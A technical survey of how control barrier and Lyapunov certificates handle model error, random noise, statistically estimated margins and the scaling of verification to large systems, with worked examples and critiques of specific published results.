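The small errors each increase the distance the car needs only slightly, and their effects roughly add up. The wet road increases it a lot by itself and also makes the other errors matter more. Adding the four extra distances to the original 25 m gives 57 m, but the car needs 66 m because a speed error adds more distance when braking is weak. Planning for every worst case at once may leave a safe set that is too small to use.

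### Measuring the error during operation

A fixed margin has to cover the worst possible error at all times. A program that measures the actual error as the machine runs could use a smaller margin.

van Wijk and colleagues did this for certificates that rely on a fallback manoeuvre, like the car's. At each moment, the filter predicts what would happen if the fallback took over, and requires the predicted h to stay above the largest possible prediction error times the Lipschitz constant of h. An acceleration error of e puts the predicted position out by ½es² after s seconds, so looking further ahead requires a larger margin.

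To reduce e, an estimator compares the system's actual motion with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to a disturbance. Suppose the disturbance is at most D and changes at a rate of at most R. After t seconds, the estimate is wrong by at most

D e^(−λt) + (R/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is how fast the estimator reacts. A constant disturbance has R = 0, and the error vanishes over time. The formula makes a very large λ look attractive, but it assumes that the program knows the state exactly. With noisy sensors, a fast estimator would mistake the noise for a disturbance.

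Their first simulation is almost the same as the car and the wall. It has a position, a speed, an acceleration limited to ±1, and a slowly changing disturbance of up to 0.08. A filter that ignored the disturbance let the system cross the boundary. A filter with a margin for the worst disturbance and a filter with the estimator both kept it safe, but the one with the estimator allowed higher speeds. With D = 0.08 and R = 0.016, an estimator with λ = 1 would cut the largest error from 0.08 to 0.016. The method's safety still depends on a fallback that works against the worst disturbance and takes over if the filter finds no permitted input.

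An estimator of this kind would not have prevented the crash on the wet road. As long as the filter commands less than 4 m/s², the brakes deliver it and the estimator has no error to detect. In the calculation with α = 1, commanded and actual braking first differ when the car is 29.7 m from the wall and needs 41.3 m to stop, so even an estimator that recognised the wet road immediately would be too late. To detect it earlier, the car would have to test its brakes while it still had ample room to stop. A sudden change from dry to wet road also breaks the assumption that the disturbance changes slowly.

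Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, estimate unknown parameters by narrowing a set of possible values. After each step, their program discards the values that could explain the observed motion only with a disturbance larger than the assumed limit. If the limit is right, the true value always remains in the set. The safety margin covers every remaining value, so it shrinks as the set does, and safety does not require an exact estimate. If the limit is too low, the program may discard the true value, and the margin is then no longer guaranteed to cover it.

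One simulation tested adaptive cruise control with updates every 0.1 seconds. The program was not given the car's air resistance or the speed of the car in front, which was 22 m/s but could have been anything from 20 to 32 m/s. The nominal controller was set to drive at 30 m/s, and the barrier function was h = D − 1.8v − 0.5, where D is the gap between the cars and v is the speed of the controlled car. Without a filter, the gap fell below the required 1.8v. Both the adaptive filter and a filter with a fixed worst-case margin prevented this, but with the fixed margin the car reacted later and had to brake harder from about seven seconds onward.

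By Liu and colleagues' figures, the margin for disturbances is about 1.1 m per step, and the unknown speed of the car in front can add as much as 2.5 m at the start. One step of full braking raises h by only about 1.1 m. The brakes therefore seem unable to meet the condition close to the edge while the speed is still so uncertain, although Liu and colleagues report a numerical check that some permitted input always meets it. The guarantee covers the update times and assumes that the state is measured exactly.

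### Lyapunov networks with a known gradient

The margin for a Lyapunov function is the mirror image of the one for a barrier function. An error of size ε(x) can raise dV/dt by up to ‖∇V‖ε(x), so the model's dV/dt has to be lower by that amount. Close to the target this is impossible. Take dx/dt = −x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and V = x². Then

dV/dt = −2x² + 2xw ≤ −2|x|(|x| − 0.1)

which is certain to be negative only when |x| > 0.1. The proof shows that the state gets to within 0.1 of the target and stays there. It cannot show more, because a constant w = 0.1 really does hold the state at x = 0.1.

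In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami trained networks to meet this stricter condition outside a small ball around the target. They built the networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and scaled the output by a constant, so the size of V's gradient has a known upper limit before training starts. This restricts what the network can represent, but less than one might expect, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant doesn't change what it proves.

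The same construction also bounds the second and third derivatives, and these bounds speed up the check. With only a bound on the gradient, the verifier computes V at the centre of a box and allows for an error proportional to the box's width. If it also computes the lower derivatives at the centre and uses the bound on the second or third, the allowance shrinks with the square or cube of the width respectively, so larger boxes pass. The table shows how long the decrease condition took to verify on a graphics card for the smallest networks.

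| System | State variables | Largest error covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N m, plus friction | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s in its turning rate | 1.9 s |
| Abstract test system | 3 | 0.1 in one equation | 1.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | friction, about 0.01 m/s² | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | wind, 0.003 m/s² | 8.4 minutes |
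| Robot arm | 8 | force of 0.025 N at its tip | 9.5 hours |

The solver dReal did not finish this check for the quadrotor within six hours, and α,β-CROWN completed it only for the pendulum. For the pendulum, the certified set filled 72% of the studied region, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller. For the cart and pole, it filled 5.4%, compared with 0.19%.

The errors these proofs cover are small, especially for the larger systems. The wind modelled for the 2 kg quadrotor exerts a force of 0.006 N, the weight of about half a gram, and even a light breeze would probably push harder. The verifier may also stop once it has the answer to within 10⁻⁶. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease is only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the target, so a check that ended this way would not strictly rule out a very slow rise in V.

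### When the model is itself a neural network

In each of these simulations, the researchers set the model error themselves, so they knew its bound, δ. On a real machine, engineers have to find δ, which is hardest when the model is a neural network trained on measurements.

The model of the landing drone in Dawson and colleagues' table was partly learned from data. Near the ground, air from the drone's rotors pushes back with a force that is difficult to write down, so a network had learned it. The drone stayed safe in every run, but Dawson and colleagues used only one set of parameters for this system, so training treated the learned force as exact. The result shows that a certificate can work with a learned model, but it gives no evidence about what happens when the learned force is wrong.

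A network's accuracy on its training data does not establish a value for δ. Suppose a network learns the car's braking from ten thousand stops on dry roads and is never wrong by more than 0.1 m/s² on those stops, but is wrong by 4 m/s² on a wet road. To get a valid limit, the engineer must add the allowance Kr from the sampling checks to the largest measured error, where K now limits how fast the model's error changes between states. A verifier can bound how fast the network's output changes, but a bound on how fast the real system's behavior changes has to come from physics or from an assumption.

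The controller affects the error as well. If the model's error is zero at the target, changes by at most Kₓ per unit of state and changes by at most Kᵤ per unit of input, Wei and colleagues use the limit

ε(x) = (Kₓ + Kᵤγ)‖x‖

where γ limits how sharply the controller reacts to the state. Their cart-and-pole controller has γ = 84. Even with Kₓ = 0 and Kᵤ = 0.01, the error could then reach 0.84 times the distance from the target. A controller that reacts strongly can give a larger certified region when the model is exact, but it also needs a more accurate model. Wei and colleagues leave the task of finding Kₓ and Kᵤ to others and state that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the limit on the model error. If that limit is a statistical estimate from data, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

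## What is left of the guarantee when noise or model error is known only in probability?

The margin Lδ covers every disturbance up to a known size δ. But gusts of wind and sensor noise often have no known maximum, and a limit that engineers estimate from data may be wrong. In either case, they can no longer prove that the system will never become unsafe. Sometimes they can still prove that the chance of it ever becoming unsafe is below, say, 1%. In other cases they can bound only the chance of an error at the next step, which is a much weaker guarantee for a machine that takes 100 steps a second.

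### A barrier function for random systems

Suppose the state moves in discrete steps, and each next state depends on the present one and on random noise. The noise has a known distribution and is independent from step to step. A stochastic barrier function B meets four conditions:

- B ≥ 0 at every state.
- B ≤ ε at every starting state.
- B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of B after one step is at most its present value.

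The last condition makes B a supermartingale, meaning that B may rise on some steps but not on average. High values of B mean danger, the reverse of the convention for h.

If such a B exists, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most ε. This follows from Ville's inequality of 1939. To prove it, we freeze the system the first time it becomes unsafe, so that B keeps its value from then on. The expected value of B still never rises, so after T steps it is at most ε. The frozen B is at least 1 in runs that have become unsafe by step T and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least the chance of becoming unsafe by step T. That chance is therefore at most ε. The same ε works for every T, so it also limits the chance of the system ever becoming unsafe.

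For example, suppose a robot's distance x from its target is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. The expected next distance is ½(1.5x) + ½(0.5x) = x. If distances of 100 m or more are unsafe, B = x/100 meets the conditions, and a robot that starts 1 m from the target has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe distance. This bound is close to the true chance. The distance shrinks toward zero in all runs that stay safe, and it is between 100 m and 150 m when a run first becomes unsafe. Since the expected distance stays at 1 m, the true chance is between 1/150 and 1/100.

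In continuous time, noise adds a term to the rate of change. For one state variable with drift f(x) and noise of strength σ(x), the condition is

f B′ + ½σ²B″ ≤ 0

The second term appears because noise pushes the state to either side equally often. Where B curves upwards, its average over the two sides is higher than its value in the middle, so noise alone raises B's expected value.

### Letting B rise a little

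Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) point out in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* that the supermartingale condition is often too strict. A weaker condition lets the expected value of B grow by up to c per step, and functions that satisfy it are called c-martingales. By the same proof, the expected value after T steps is at most ε + cT, which also bounds the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps.

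The guarantee again has a time limit, because the bound grows with the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.000001, the bound is 0.011 at 10,000 steps, which is 100 seconds at 100 steps a second. Near a million steps, or 2 hours and 47 minutes, it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

Santoyo and colleagues use a condition that also depends on the state. In continuous time, the expected rate of change of B must be at most β − αB, so B may rise where it is low but has to fall on average where it is above β/α. If β ≤ α, the chance of becoming unsafe within T seconds is at most

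1 − (1 − B(x₀)) e^(−βT)

With B(x₀) = 0.001 and β = 0.000001 per second, this bound is 63% after a million seconds, when the linear bound has reached 100%. It is never worse than the linear bound with the same β, but it also approaches 100% as time increases. B is computed by sum-of-squares programming, which can also be used to search for a controller that lowers the bound to a chosen failure probability.

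### Unbounded noise and a bounded safe set

For some systems, no choice of B can remove the time limit. Consider

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w

where w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 4. The system halves its distance from zero at every step, so without noise it would be perfectly safe. The best place to be is x = 0, because the next state is then centred in the safe set. Even from there, the chance of leaving at the next step is the chance that |w| > 4, which is 0.000063. The chance of surviving 100,000 steps is therefore at most (1 − 0.000063)^100,000, which is below 0.2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Any valid B must then be at least 1 at every state.

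The argument covers every system whose noise can push it out of the safe set with at least some fixed positive probability from any state. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same point for bounded safe sets and Gaussian noise in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. Santoyo and colleagues make the stronger claim that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. Taken literally, this is false because the constant function B = 1 is always a supermartingale, though it proves nothing about safety.

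A certificate with a time limit still works here, but how tight its bound is depends heavily on the choice of B. With B = x²/16, the expected next value is B/4 + 1/16, so c = 1/16, and the bound from x = 0 reaches 1 after 16 steps. With B = e^(0.3(x² − 16)), c is about 0.0048, and the bound reaches 1 after 207 steps. This function is almost flat in the middle of the safe set and steep near the edge, so noise in the middle raises it very little. At 100 steps, the second bound is 49%, whereas the true chance of having left the safe set is about 5%.

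The example also shows that a published formula is wrong. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states a bound for the case in which the expected next value of B is at most B/α + β. In the example, B = x²/16 gives α = 4 and β = 1/16, so the formula puts the chance of staying safe for any number of steps at 91.7% or more. The true chance over 100,000 steps is below 0.2%. (The theorem assumes a bounded state space, but cutting the noise off at ±10 would satisfy this and barely change the result.) The formula bounds the chance of being unsafe at step T, which is much smaller than the chance of having been unsafe at some step up to T. Santoyo and colleagues avoid the mistake by treating this case separately.

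### Assumptions that restore an all-time guarantee

The simplest assumption is bounded noise. If |w| never exceeds 2, then |0.5x + w| ≤ 4 whenever |x| ≤ 4, and the safe set is forward invariant with certainty. But standard normal noise exceeds 2 in magnitude on 4.6% of steps, so an engineer who assumes this bound needs a physical reason for it.

Alternatively, the noise may vanish at the target, as it does for the robot whose distance grows by half or halves. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, use this assumption. If the expected rate of change of a Lyapunov function V is negative wherever V < c, except at the target, the system stays in that set for ever and converges to the target with probability at least

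1 − V(x₀)/c

This is Ville's inequality with B = V/c. It guarantees almost nothing for a trajectory that starts near the edge of the set, and a 90% guarantee requires V(x₀) ≤ 0.1c. If V is quadratic and there are six state variables, the states that meet this condition make up only 0.1% of the set's volume.

Su and colleagues train V as a neural network on a version of Zubov's equation that includes noise, and check the result with an SMT solver. Near the target they use a quadratic function, as in the deterministic case, but noise can make a function that would otherwise decrease grow on average. For dx = −ax dt + sx dw and V = x², the expected rate of change of V is −(2a − s²)x², which is negative only if s² < 2a. Noise that vanishes at the target, as it does here, is a reasonable model of a motor whose force is off by a random percentage, but not of wind, which also blows at the target.

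When the risk fades over time, engineers can split the problem at some time T. In *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) look for a function that proves an exponentially shrinking bound on the chance of failing after T, so they need a separate certificate only for the period up to T. For the robot, √x is such a function. Its expected value is multiplied by 0.966 at each step, so the chance of reaching 100 m at any time after step T is at most 0.966^T/10, which is about 0.01% for T = 200.

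Feng and colleagues also stop tracking a run once the system leaves a stated domain. A run that leaves through a part of the boundary not marked as unsafe counts as free of failure, even if it would fail later. This makes an all-time bound possible even with noise that never vanishes, but the bound covers only what happens before the system leaves the domain.

### Tasks that end

Many machines need to stay safe only until they finish a job. Cao, Wang and colleagues compare certificates for reaching a target set before leaving the safe set. The system with normal noise is certain to leave |x| ≤ 4 eventually, but it may well reach a smaller set first. Suppose it starts at x = 2 and has to reach |x| ≤ 1.7. The function B = x⁴/256 is a supermartingale at every safe state outside the target, and it equals 1/16 at the start. The system therefore reaches the target first with probability at least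 93.75%.

A certificate for a task with a deadline can also depend on the number of steps left. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) give each step its own function and allow a small violation of the certificate's condition at each step. The violations add up over the task and reduce the guaranteed probability of success, much as the term cT does. Mazouz et al. use polynomials instead of neural networks, partly because they consider network verifiers limited to simple architectures.

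With a fixed deadline, an engineer can also learn more from a failed search for a certificate. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, considers bounded safe sets with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction at every state. If the true probability of leaving the safe set before the deadline is strictly below the permitted level from every starting state, a polynomial certificate in state and time exists. For polynomial dynamics, and under a standard algebraic condition on the sets, a sum-of-squares search will find one if the degree keeps increasing. The required degree isn't known in advance, so a search that has failed up to degree ten doesn't show that no certificate exists. The noise that rules out an all-time guarantee helps the proof, because it makes the survival probability a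 smooth function that polynomials can approximate.

### Neural supermartingales

Zhi and colleagues train a stochastic barrier as a neural network by turning the four conditions into a loss of the usual kind. They estimate the expected next value of B at each sampled state by averaging over several random next states. A further term penalises B if the guarantee 1 − B is lower than the share of simulated runs that stayed safe. Without this term, training could return a valid B that guarantees nothing. The term improved the guaranteed probabilities by 47.5% on average.

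The check divides the range of the noise into cells and uses the highest value that B can take in each. This gives a guaranteed upper limit on the expected value, which an average over samples would not. The check does this on a grid of states and requires a margin that covers the gaps between them, like the margin Kr for deterministic certificates.

The experiments used four simulated systems with neural controllers, and each sensor reading had a uniformly distributed error of at most r. Zhi and colleagues first tried to prove that no run could ever fail. The table shows the results of these attempts and the average time to train and check a certificate that gives a probability of safety over all time.

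| System | Largest r with certain safety proved | Next r tested | Failed simulations at that r | Time, one-step condition | Time, two-step condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 0.01 | 0.03 | 207 | 2,319 s | 1,876 s |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0.01 | 675 | 1,942 s | 1,524 s |
| Tora | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1,113 | 280 s | 219 s |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 43 | 587 s | 314 s |

The two-step condition lets the expected value of B rise by up to c in one step, as long as it does not rise over two steps. The values of B at even steps form a supermartingale that starts at B(x₀), and those at odd steps form another whose expected starting value is at most B(x₀) + c. The chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most the sum, 2B(x₀) + c. This bound is looser but takes about 25% less time to obtain. For the cart at r = 0.01 and Tora at r = 0.02, only a two-step version of the conditions for certain safety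 succeeded.

At higher noise, the all-time guarantees fell toward zero, and Zhi and colleagues turned to guarantees with a time limit. The simulated probabilities stayed within their certified bounds throughout, but Zhi and colleagues report averages over 10,000 random starting states. An average guarantee of 90% could mean 90% from every state, or 100% from nine-tenths of the states and 0% from the rest. Their linear bounds with a time limit rely on the c-martingale argument. Their exponential lower bounds use the faulty formula, and agreement with simulation does not make that formula correct.

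### Margins estimated from data

These certificates all assume a known noise distribution. For a drone carrying an unknown load in an unknown wind, a program has only the drone's measurements from which to estimate the model's error, so the safety margin it sets holds only with some probability. The strength of this guarantee depends on the period that the probability covers and on what the method assumes about future data.

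| Method | What the probability covers | What it assumes about future data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | all states, and therefore all time | the model error is a fixed function of the assumed smoothness |
| Conformal prediction on single steps | one step | the next error is exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| Conformal prediction on whole runs | one run | the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones |
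| Weighted conformal prediction | one step | the errors change slowly |
| E-values | all time for the test, one step for the barrier condition | the risk rises by no more than a known amount |

A Gaussian process treats the model error as a random smooth function. From the measured errors, it computes a best guess and a standard deviation at every state. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and large far from them. The filter uses a multiple of it as the margin. If the multiple is large enough, the margin can be valid at all states at once with, say, 99% probability. The 1% risk does not grow with time, because the error function does not change and a margin that is valid at every state stays valid.

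The weak point is the assumed smoothness. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) notes that the method relies on a well-calibrated model. The engineer chooses a length scale ℓ, roughly the distance over which the error changes noticeably. With the most common choice of process, one exact measurement reduces the standard deviation at a distance r to √(1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²)) of its original value. For example, if the program has measured the braking error at 20 m/s and needs a margin at 21 m/s, the standard deviation there falls to 10% of its original value when ℓ is 10 m/s, but only to 80% when ℓ is 1 m/s. An engineer who assumes 10 m/s when the truth is 1 m/s therefore gets a margin eight times too small.

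Conformal prediction needs no such assumption about the shape of the error. With 99 recorded errors, for example, it sorts them by size and uses the 95th as the margin. If the next error is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 5%. At 100 steps a second, the error could still exceed the margin five times a second on average.

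To cover a whole run, an engineer can record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and use the 95th smallest of these values as the margin. This gives a 95% chance that the error in the next run never exceeds the margin. A failure probability of one in a million would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, because with fewer runs even the largest recorded error is not a large enough margin.

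Exchangeability often fails in a closed loop. Changing the margin changes what the filter does and therefore which states the machine visits, and the errors in those states may differ from the recorded ones. For example, if a drone's margin shrinks, it will fly closer to walls, where air flows differently than in the open space where it recorded its errors.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, deal with changing errors by training a small neural network during the flight to estimate the part of the dynamics that the known model leaves out. The network is a neural ODE, so it outputs a rate of change, which a solver turns into predicted states. The system retrains the network twice a second, updates the conformal margin ten times a second and runs the safety filter 100 times a second. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a 38 g quadrotor that flew a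 figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s.

Their conformal margin gives an error i steps old the weight ρ^i, for some ρ below 1, so recent errors count more. This limits the damage from old data but does not remove it. In general, the true coverage falls short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the errors have changed, and the guarantee Pan and colleagues state omits this shortfall. The weighting also limits how high the target can be. The unknown next error has weight 1, and all past errors together have weight at most ρ/(1 − ρ), so the margin is finite only if the target is at most ρ. A target of 99.9999% therefore needs a memory of about a million steps, which is nearly three hours at 100 steps a second and far too long when the wind is changing.

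Pan and colleagues write that their method guarantees safety "at all time", but the probability they derive applies to a single test point. In the simulations, the target probability that the error would fall within the margin was 60%. If steps were independent, the chance of it staying within the margin for ten steps in a row would be 0.6%. A step outside the margin need not cause a crash, because the filter is designed for the worst error inside the margin and the real error is usually milder. Safe flights are therefore quite possible, but they do not follow from the theorem.

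### Evidence that accumulates during operation

Trakas and colleagues apply Ville's inequality to a statistical test of the margin. After each step, their program computes the barrier loss, the amount by which the real h fell below the model's prediction. A candidate margin c is good enough if the next loss exceeds it with probability below α. The program tries to reject the opposite hypothesis, that this probability is always at least α.

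The evidence against the hypothesis is a number E, which starts at 1. With α = 0.1 and one possible choice of betting factor, the program multiplies E by 1.05 after each step where the loss stays within c, and by 0.55 after each step where the loss exceeds c. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. E is then a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The program can therefore check E after every step and accept the margin once E reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a bad one. A fixed-sample test does not allow this, because each repeated check adds another chance of error. Values such as E are called e-values.

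E reaches 20 after 62 steps without an excess, and each excess adds about 12 steps. Smaller risks take much longer. For α = 0.000001, each step without an excess can multiply E by at most about 1.000001, so reaching 20 takes about three million such steps in a row, or more than eight hours at 100 steps a second.

The 5% is the test's risk of error over all time. Acceptance shows only that the margin was good enough at some earlier time. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume a limit on how much the risk can have risen since then and add that limit to α. The sum, α₀, bounds the chance of violating the barrier condition at the next step. The assumed limit has to come from knowledge of the system, because neither the data nor the test can establish how quickly the risk may rise.

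The method also starts from a large fallback margin that is known to cover every possible loss and to always leave the filter a permitted input. A machine that kept this margin would certainly be safe for all time. The e-values let the machine move more freely, but with a small risk at every step.

### From one step to a whole day

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, discusses per-step risk in a footnote. If the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the chance of no error in n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The union bound gives a lower figure, 1 − nε. The table compares the two for one error per million steps and 100 steps a second.

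| Time | Steps | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60,000 | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 69.8% | 64.0% |
| 2 hours 47 minutes | 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 1 day | 8,640,000 | 0.02% | no guarantee |

These are lower limits, so the real system may be much safer, but with a risk of one in a million per step, practically no guarantee is left after a day.

The product formula assumes that ε limits the risk at each step whatever has happened before. Independent errors satisfy this, but independence is not necessary. The union bound needs only the average risk of each step over all possible histories. Suppose exactly one fault occurs in every million steps, with each step equally likely. The average risk per step is one in a million, but the chance of completing the million steps without a fault is zero. The union bound is consistent with this, while the product formula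 incorrectly gives a chance of at least 36.8%. The formula fails because the risk rises with each step that passes without a fault, until a fault is certain on the last step if none has occurred.

The e-value method limits the risk at each step given everything that has happened so far, so the product formula applies, apart from the chance of accepting a bad margin. With α₀ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 0.5% after 50 steps. Ordinary conformal prediction limits only the average risk, so the union bound applies instead.

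Some risks do not grow with the number of steps. If a Gaussian process's bound on the model error has a 1% chance of being wrong, that chance stays 1% however long the system runs. An engineer who multiplied 99% by itself for every step would reject a margin that has a 99% chance of holding forever. When fresh noise enters at each step, however, the engineer does need to multiply the per-step probabilities of safety or add the per-step probabilities of failure, unless a supermartingale shows that the risk fades.

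For a 99% chance of a day without error, the product formula requires a risk of about one in 860 million per step. Confirming this by testing, with 95% confidence and assuming independent steps, would take about 300 days of error-free operation under unchanging conditions.

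## How large a system can be certified?

A verifier that covers the state space with cells needs many more of them for each extra state variable. With 100 cells along each axis, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with six has 10¹². At a million cells a second, the verifier would need a hundredth of a second for two variables, 12 days for six and three million years for ten.

Branch-and-bound does better than a uniform grid because it splits only the difficult boxes. But if the bound on a box is loose along every axis, the verifier has to halve the box along every axis. With n variables that gives 2ⁿ smaller boxes, which is 64 for six variables and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

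### What the hardness results rule out

For general systems, a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2013) proves that two problems are NP-hard for polynomial dynamics of low degree, typically three: deciding whether a system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and deciding whether the unit ball is forward invariant. An algorithm that solved either problem in polynomial time for every such system could also be used to solve thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which no fast method is known. In the unit ball problem, the candidate h = 1 − ‖x‖² is already given, so even checking a certificate is hard.

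A classic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Given n weights a₁ to aₙ, can they be split into two groups with the same total? Consider the polynomial

p(x) = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)²

The polynomial p is zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the weights marked 1 have the same sum as those marked −1. So p is positive everywhere exactly when no equal split exists. A point where p is not positive could be any of 2ⁿ candidates, even though p has only degree four. With cubic dynamics and a quadratic h, dh/dt also has degree four. Neural networks are no easier, since Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

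These theorems concern the worst case in a large family of systems, so a particular drone may still be easy to certify. They don't rule out a verifier that is fast on most systems and returns "unknown" on the rest, or fast methods for narrower families. For example, deciding whether a linear system is stable takes polynomial time, and ordinary software does it for thousands of variables.

### The largest systems so far

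*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) proves safety for the largest systems, but it relies on monotonicity, a property that only some systems have. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested their multi-agent method, GCBF+, on very large groups of simulated agents. The table compares these results with the largest systems from earlier sections.

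| System | State variables | Dynamics | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator network | 13,659 | nonlinear, monotone | proof | Alavi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | nonlinear, monotone | proof | Alavi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Artificial test system | 500 | linear | statistical, under assumptions | Zanotta and colleagues, 2026 |
| The same kind of test system | 20 | linear | proof by sums of squares | Zanotta and colleagues, 2026 |
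| Ratschan 9D | 9 | nonlinear | proof | Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2026 |
| Robot arm | 8 | nonlinear | proof, with a small disturbance | Wei and colleagues, 2026 |
| Flat quadrotor with lidar | 8 | nonlinear | proof | Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Groups of agents | 1,024 agents | nonlinear | none, simulation only | GCBF+, 2024 |
| F-16 jet | 16 | nonlinear | none, simulation only | *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, 2023 |

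Every proof in the table for more than nine variables is for a monotone or linear system. There is little evidence for systems of intermediate size, partly because there are few test problems. Of the 233 published problems that Cao and colleagues collected for their benchmark, only 29 had five or more state variables, and 7 of those remained after they removed duplicates, close variants and cases outside their scope.

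### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if raising a state variable or an input never lowers any state variable later. If f(x, u) is the next state, this means

x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v)

where ≤ has to hold for each variable separately. The car and the wall form a monotone system if we describe the car by its speed and its position p = −d. Of two cars that brake equally, the one that starts further ahead and faster stays at least as far ahead and at least as fast. A pendulum is not monotone, because it swings back and the order reverses.

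The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe state is unsafe too. This condition fits upper limits, such as the wall, a maximum traffic density or a maximum drug concentration, but not a car that must stay between both edges of its lane. For a finished closed loop, an engineer could prove separately that it respects each limit, reversing all the signs for one of them, but a controller has to respect both limits at once.

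Under these two conditions, Alavi and colleagues prove that the system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate, which in the convention used here is an h that never increases when a state variable increases. The "if" part follows by the usual induction. For the other direction, suppose the system is safe, and let S be the set of all states it reaches and all states below them. If x is in S, then x ≤ y for some reached state y, so f(x) ≤ f(y). Since f(y) is also reached, f(x) is in S. No state in S is unsafe, because a reached state above it would then be unsafe as well. The function that equals 1 on S and −1 elsewhere is therefore a monotone certificate.

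The benefit is in the checking. Take a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, and suppose the verifier confirms one statement:

if h(a) ≥ 0, then h(f(b)) ≥ 0

Let x be any state in the box with h(x) ≥ 0. Since a ≤ x, we have h(a) ≥ h(x) ≥ 0, so the statement gives h(f(b)) ≥ 0. Since f(x) ≤ f(b), it follows that h(f(x)) ≥ h(f(b)) ≥ 0. Checking two corners is therefore enough for the whole box, however many variables there are. The verifier can use a simulator that returns the next state instead of the system's equations. But the argument assumes that the system is monotone, which no finite number of simulations can establish.

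Boxes that straddle the edge of the safe set are hard to check, because the upper corner b lies outside the set and the system must return from there in one step. On a road with two segments, the one-step check needed 103,000 boxes. Alavi and colleagues avoid this with K-induction, which assumes that the last K states were all safe and proves that the next one is. This gives the system K steps to return from b. With K = 100, four boxes were enough for the same road, and training took 0.05 seconds.

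The large experiments ran on a laptop:

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Oscillators, each linked to all others | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 6.6 minutes |
| Populations (Lotka–Volterra) | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Ribosomes moving along a gene transcript | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
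| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |

In every row the number of samples is n + 3K + 1. Alavi and colleagues also prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n, but their proof assumes that the number of boxes does not depend on n. In their tests it does, because a state is unsafe if any one variable passes its limit, and each variable needs its own unsafe box. A box shared by two variables would have the all-zero state as its lower corner, and the system is allowed to start in that state. The growth is still linear in these tests because the unsafe sets are so simple.

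The size of the certificate can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Alavi and colleagues show that their network can approximate any smooth monotone function, but the construction uses one branch of the network for each point of a grid. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 in ten dimensions would require 26 billion branches, while the experiments used three.

### How hard were these tests?

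Monotone systems allow an even shorter proof when some state b satisfies f(b) ≤ b under the highest input. Every state below b then moves to a state below b, so the box under b is forward invariant. One simulator query is enough to prove this in any number of dimensions.

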